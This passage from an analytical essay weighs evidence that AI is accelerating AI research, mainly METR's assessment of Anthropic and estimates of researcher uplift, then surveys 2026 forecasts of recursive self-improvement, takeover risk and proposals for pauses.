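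The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 is probably the better guide to Anthropic's pace.

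The result depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. An earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

The index's points come from the fitted curves rather than from a direct measure of usefulness, so twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point is worth the same at every level. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate covers only abilities on well-specified tasks, and progress on choosing a research direction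 could be slower.

### The cause of the acceleration and the redactions

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

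Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, in which it found nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

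The hidden evidence might make a stronger case than the public figures. But METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement by people who saw the data, not a measurement.

That judgement also leaves room for disagreement about the threshold. If AI alone must double the pace, 1.7 times isn't enough. If the overall pace must double and AI must plausibly be the reason, a pace of 1.9 times that is still rising comes very close, and Anthropic need only expect the doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

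### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has roughly doubled overall progress. Her argument has three steps:

1. Larger training runs supply part of normal progress, and they aren't growing any faster than before. Software progress must therefore more than double. It must go 2.5 times as fast if software normally supplies two thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast if it supplies half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
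2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace, the uplift has to go on growing, and Cotra guesses that after several months it must be about 10.

A rough calculation shows how much the third step can add. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and has now been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then about 2.3 times what it would have been on the old trend. If each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 19% slower, the mildest case in Kwa's timelines model, progress is now 22% slower than it would otherwise be. Making up for that takes 64% more labour, so the uplift needed rises from 6.25, the square of 2.5, to about 10.

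Cotra stresses that an uplift of 10 is worth much more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because it means everyone does everything ten times as fast.

The third step improves on Redwood Research's rule of thumb, which leaves out diminishing returns. But the estimate of 10 also depends on starting from a full doubling. If AI alone has made progress only 1.7 times as fast, Redwood Research's constants give an uplift of 3.7, and the same allowance for six months of harder discoveries raises it to about 5.

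Cotra noted that Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which is weak support for the estimate of 10. The reported figure came from polls on the company's internal chat, where people used emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have far better models and more practice with them, but they may also misjudge the gain.

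In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had some doubts about even these figures.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa started instead from Anthropic's count of merged code, which had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. In Kwa's simplest model, this rise implies a labour uplift of 2.8 if coding used to take up half of a researcher's time.

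That model assumes researchers go on spending half their time on code. They might spend less if faster coding left them waiting on other work, or more if extra code could replace some of that work. Kwa found that this made surprisingly little difference:

| Can extra code replace other work? | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
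| With difficulty | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Easily | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

In the first row, coding is so fast that researchers have most of the day for other work. In the last row, coding has sped up much less, but researchers do more of it. These effects nearly cancel when code output has risen eightfold, but they wouldn't if it had risen much more or much less.

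The code itself is a bigger source of uncertainty. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, and less with code that could ruin a large experiment. Allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a very uncertain figure from METR's study of open-source developers, the estimate falls to about 2. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the rise to 8 times in mid-2026.

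Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered with before, because it now takes little effort or because they enjoy it. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he acknowledges that some colleagues disagree. The estimate assumes that AI helps only with coding, so any help with ideas or analysis would raise it.

Kwa suggested that Anthropic would reach its threshold at an uplift of 3.5. That uplift would double software progress, but the threshold concerns overall progress, and doubling that would take an uplift of about 5.3 under Redwood Research's rule.

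Kwa's figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for October, so both could be right if AI's help grew very quickly. Uplift minus one would have to rise from 1.5 to 9, doubling about every two months. If uplift minus one doubled in five months, as Kokotajlo assumed in August, uplift would have reached 4 by October. Under Redwood Research's rule, that would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to what METR attributed to AI. The public evidence therefore fits an uplift of 4 or 5 at least as well as one of 10.

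### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli argues that even this may be too high, because METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice the experiment compute that its earlier trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

By Redwood Research's rule, a pace of 1.9 requires a labour uplift of 4.7 if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.7 if compute is twice that level. The lower figure is close to Kwa's estimate.

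Tadepalli thinks extra experiment compute is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. This is a good argument, but it makes the cause of any acceleration harder to identify. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, the acceleration would come from the chips and the AI together. Anthropic's threshold excludes faster growth in compute, but it isn't obvious whether that exclusion applies here.

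Tadepalli also tested high estimates of uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. On his assumptions, a company with an uplift of 7 would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its AI. He got the first figure by treating sevenfold speed as equal to 49 times as many people. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3. But the answers measure only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, and they come from a different company. They still give good reason to doubt an uplift of 12, but less reason to doubt one of 4.

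### Whether Anthropic has passed the crossover

If Bostrom's crossover is measured by AI's share of progress, it comes when AI doubles the pace, which gives a share of 50%. An acceleration of 1.7 due to AI gives a share of 1 − 1/1.7, or 41%, which is short of the crossover. The same company could, in the same month, have a labour uplift of 10, which gives AI 90% of research labour and is far past the crossover if it is measured by share of labour.

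The table applies both tests to METR's range, on the assumption that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The labour uplift is calculated using Redwood Research's rule, with experiment compute staying on its old trend and no adjustment for discoveries getting harder.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI | AI's share of progress | Labour uplift needed | AI's share of labour |
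|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, all developers included | 1.3 | 23% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1.5, bottom of the interval | 1.4 | 29% | 2.4 | 58% |
| 1.9, main estimate | 1.7 | 41% | 3.7 | 73% |
| 2.8, top of the interval | 2.4 | 58% | 7.8 | 87% |

AI has reached the crossover in every row of the table when measured by labour, but only in the last row when measured by overall progress. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it would account for half of progress once the total pace reached 2.25 times the old one, a figure within METR's interval. Extra experiment compute would lower AI's share. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its trend implied, removing AI would cut the pace from 1.9 to 1.24 times the old one, a loss of 35%.

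The stricter reading of Anthropic's threshold requires AI alone to double the pace of progress, which is equivalent to AI contributing 50% of all progress. A company applying this reading would therefore be watching for Bostrom's crossover.

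## Why forecasters moved from AGI to the automation of AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their AI R&D thresholds by how much of the work AI does or how much it speeds the work up, not by whether a model has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can. Many forecasters have also shifted their focus from AGI to the automation of AI R&D. For example, Greenblatt's 2025 update has "AGI timeline" in its title, but it discusses the chances that AI will fully automate AI R&D before 2028 or by 2033.

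The case for the change has five premises:

1. AGI is too vague to forecast.
2. AI will take over AI research before it takes over most other work.
3. Automated AI research will then speed up progress towards everything else.
4. Observers can watch it happen inside a few companies.
5. People therefore have to make the main decisions about safety before it happens.

### Dates that depend on the wording

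A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, found a median forecast of 2047 for machines that could beat people at every possible task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year when the chance would reach a given level.

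The AI Futures Project concluded that most experts hadn't thought deeply about the question. It has largely replaced the term AGI with milestones such as the automated coder, and now uses AGI only as a loose name for these milestones collectively.

Both of the survey's definitions were fairly clear, so the inconsistent answers are better evidence of shallow opinions than of a vague term. Experts might answer just as inconsistently about a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

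Some early forecasts of human-level AI have held up surprisingly well. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of AGI by 2028. These forecasts were useful even though "human-level AI" and "AGI" are vague terms, but the vagueness will make it hard to agree on whether they were right.

### Recursive self-improvement as the new term

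The new vocabulary has some of the same problems. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, spread across social media after Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude was writing. When OpenAI announced its research intern in September, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seemed to be the company's "new AGI", and that OpenAI hadn't explained the abbreviation in the announcement.

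*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an easy version from a hard one. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the hard version, which is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI, an AI redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the easy sense in February 2026. The first part of his *On Recursive Self-Improvement* is subtitled "Thoughts on the automation of AI research", and the second part covers what policymakers should do. In November Ball wrote a post on the terminology of RSI and how to approach it, which Mowshowitz discussed alongside that month's new forecasts. Mowshowitz accepts that RSI won't begin at a single moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point when people are increasingly out of the loop and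 progress is accelerating, with many years' worth of further progress likely to follow.

Precise milestones such as the SAR avoid much of this confusion, but public discussion mostly uses the looser term.

### Whether AI research comes first

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. He wrote in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

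Patel's argument starts with AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. He thinks these abilities matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mainly wants whatever makes training more efficient, even if nobody knows why it works.

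Much of that progress may come from persistence and from connecting ideas that already exist. Patel gives the example of the transformer, introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. This supports the view that AI research could be automated first, as does Cotra's earlier point that developers have a lot of code to train on and get quick feedback.

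However, the comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training method takes an experiment. A laboratory with enough chips for 20 experiments a month would need more than four years to test 1,000 ideas. Persistence therefore helps less in AI research than in mathematics, unless very small experiments can show which ideas will work at full scale.

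In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, disputed the view that AI research will be automated before most other work. They argued that most of AI's value and the growth it brings will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, with R&D contributing much less. In their view, a researcher's job requires so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could also do a large share of other jobs. If they are right, the full automation of research would give little advance warning of broad automation.

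Their point about value doesn't count against the milestone, because a warning sign can be useful even if it is worth little money. Their point about abilities is more serious, and the evidence on it so far is mixed. AI has taken over much of the coding in AI research, but people still do much of the planning.

### From AI research to everything else

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is whether there will be a software intelligence explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. The wide ranges in estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, support Erdil's caution but don't favour any particular probability.

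Tadepalli also raises an objection that applies even if AI research does speed up. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as one more advance in AI research, but people who expect TED-AI to take a long time usually dispute this. They argue that AI companies will need data from fields outside AI research, which better researchers can't simply produce. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only the automation of AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

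The forecasts depend heavily on the step from a SAR to TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues think a SAR is likely in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 70% and TED-AI can't come before it, their range implies that, once a SAR arrives that year, TED-AI has a 50% to 93% chance of following before the year ends. METR's evidence supports the 70% but isn't relevant to the chance that TED-AI follows so soon.

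Kokotajlo replies that limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates, and that AI would then learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Christiano likewise expects superintelligence to be good at learning from the real world, and thinks people might have little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

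This reply works for some kinds of data. If an AI needs 10,000 examples to learn a job and its developer can collect 1,000 a month, learning the job takes ten months. An AI that learned 100 times as efficiently would need 100 examples, which the developer could collect in three days. But if each example takes a year to show whether a decision was right, as with some medical treatments, the first result will take a year however efficiently the AI learns. The reply also assumes that automated researchers will make learning much more efficient, and nobody knows how hard that is.

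In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the main delay would come later still, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. This view is compatible with an early TED-AI, since that milestone depends on what AI can do, not on how many employers use it.

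### What observers can see

In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) writes that only a few organisations, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, run thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. Observers therefore have few organisations to watch, and they can see changes in a company's research well before any effect appears in economic statistics.

They may still find it hard to interpret what they see. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its R&D work was led by AI. Narayanan welcomed the chart but warned against reading too much into it. Delegating a task doesn't fully automate it, and automating many tasks doesn't automate the whole process. Automating the process may not make progress faster, and faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

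Narayanan's main example is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off, and the companies still need engineers. Narayanan expects something similar in research, where people will hand over the tasks they understand well enough to specify and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%.

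He adds that researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. METR's assessment partly addresses this criticism because it measured the pace of Anthropic's progress as well as the use of AI. But it measured that pace mainly with well-specified tasks, and a loss of variety in research ideas might take years to affect scores on those tasks.

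The evidence also comes from companies with a financial interest in what it shows. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. This is a good reason to want independent access at more companies, but a weaker reason to think Anthropic exaggerated the acceleration, since METR thought the company's public report in August had understated it.

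### Deciding before the milestone

Paul Christiano, who predicted a gradual start to takeoff in 2018, now thinks the fast part could be close. He leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go at full speed without precautions. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead at full speed.

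Christiano wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it, and the company would then have much more to lose by waiting. Lifland and colleagues similarly think China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and that companies aren't on track to align one. They want an industry-wide pause or a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement.

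The risk of theft is a strong reason to decide early, because better security takes time to build. An international agreement also takes time. Two-year negotiations that began only when a SAR arrived would finish far too late if TED-AI followed within months.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between a 20% and a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 isn't huge, and that either is high enough for the world to need a serious plan. The case for preparing therefore depends less on the forecasts than the case for an immediate pause does.

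Lambert is more sceptical. He argues that the competitive culture around the San Francisco laboratories amplifies any worry about AI, and notes that the main risks predicted in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when expected. That record is a good reason to give confident forecasts of dates less weight, but it is weaker evidence about the present risk, because AI did far less of the research then than it does now.

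Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, but he considers a fully closed research loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or training compute. He wants people to stay involved at enough points in the process to remain in control. Anthropic has already moved in this direction. Reuters reported on 30 November that the company would adopt a waiting period before using its frontier AI to improve future models. The report, as quoted by Abrahams (2026), calls this a "speed limit" on full recursive self-improvement. Abrahams complained that words such as "improve" are vague, and such a rule does need to specify which uses count.

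### How far the shift went

Many people in the AI world now believe that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is important. The sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) describes a widespread belief among researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates that self-improving AI will lead to a fast takeoff.

Forecasters still ask about general ability. A combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, which the AI Futures Project cited in December 2025, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The website of Kokotajlo and colleagues still discusses when "AGI will be built". Most of the November 2026 forecasts also end with AI that is better than people at nearly everything, reached through automated research.

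In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
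| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, with no slowdown | About 33% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs, while the panel's milestone requires automating every non-physical occupation. If AI could do 500 of 1,000 occupations in 2030, and the number left halved every three years, it would reach 95% in 2040 but still have one occupation left in 2057. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment. Even so, the panel's dates are so much later that many of its members probably doubt that automated research would quickly lead to the automation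 of everything else.

### What the new focus leaves out

These milestones mostly leave out robots because AI research happens on computers. Lifland told AXRP that in the *AI 2027* scenario, robots that build more robots come in 2028, the year after the intelligence explosion. Robotics could also advance separately. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A country could automate many of its factories with such robots while its AI companies were still far from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

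Forecasts of automated research are also of little use for predicting how fast AI will spread through the economy. One alternative is to extrapolate revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in 2038. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A laboratory can become much better at research without finding more customers, so neither trend reliably predicts the other.

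Focusing on Anthropic and OpenAI may also lead forecasters to overlook other developers. Tadepalli had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a serious competitor because he thought better internal models would keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Then Google DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up on many public benchmarks, although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help with research doesn't yet decide which developer leads. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic and OpenAI may still have better unreleased models. A developer could also catch up by theft, as Christiano and Lifland fear, and would then have a SAR without automating any of its own research.
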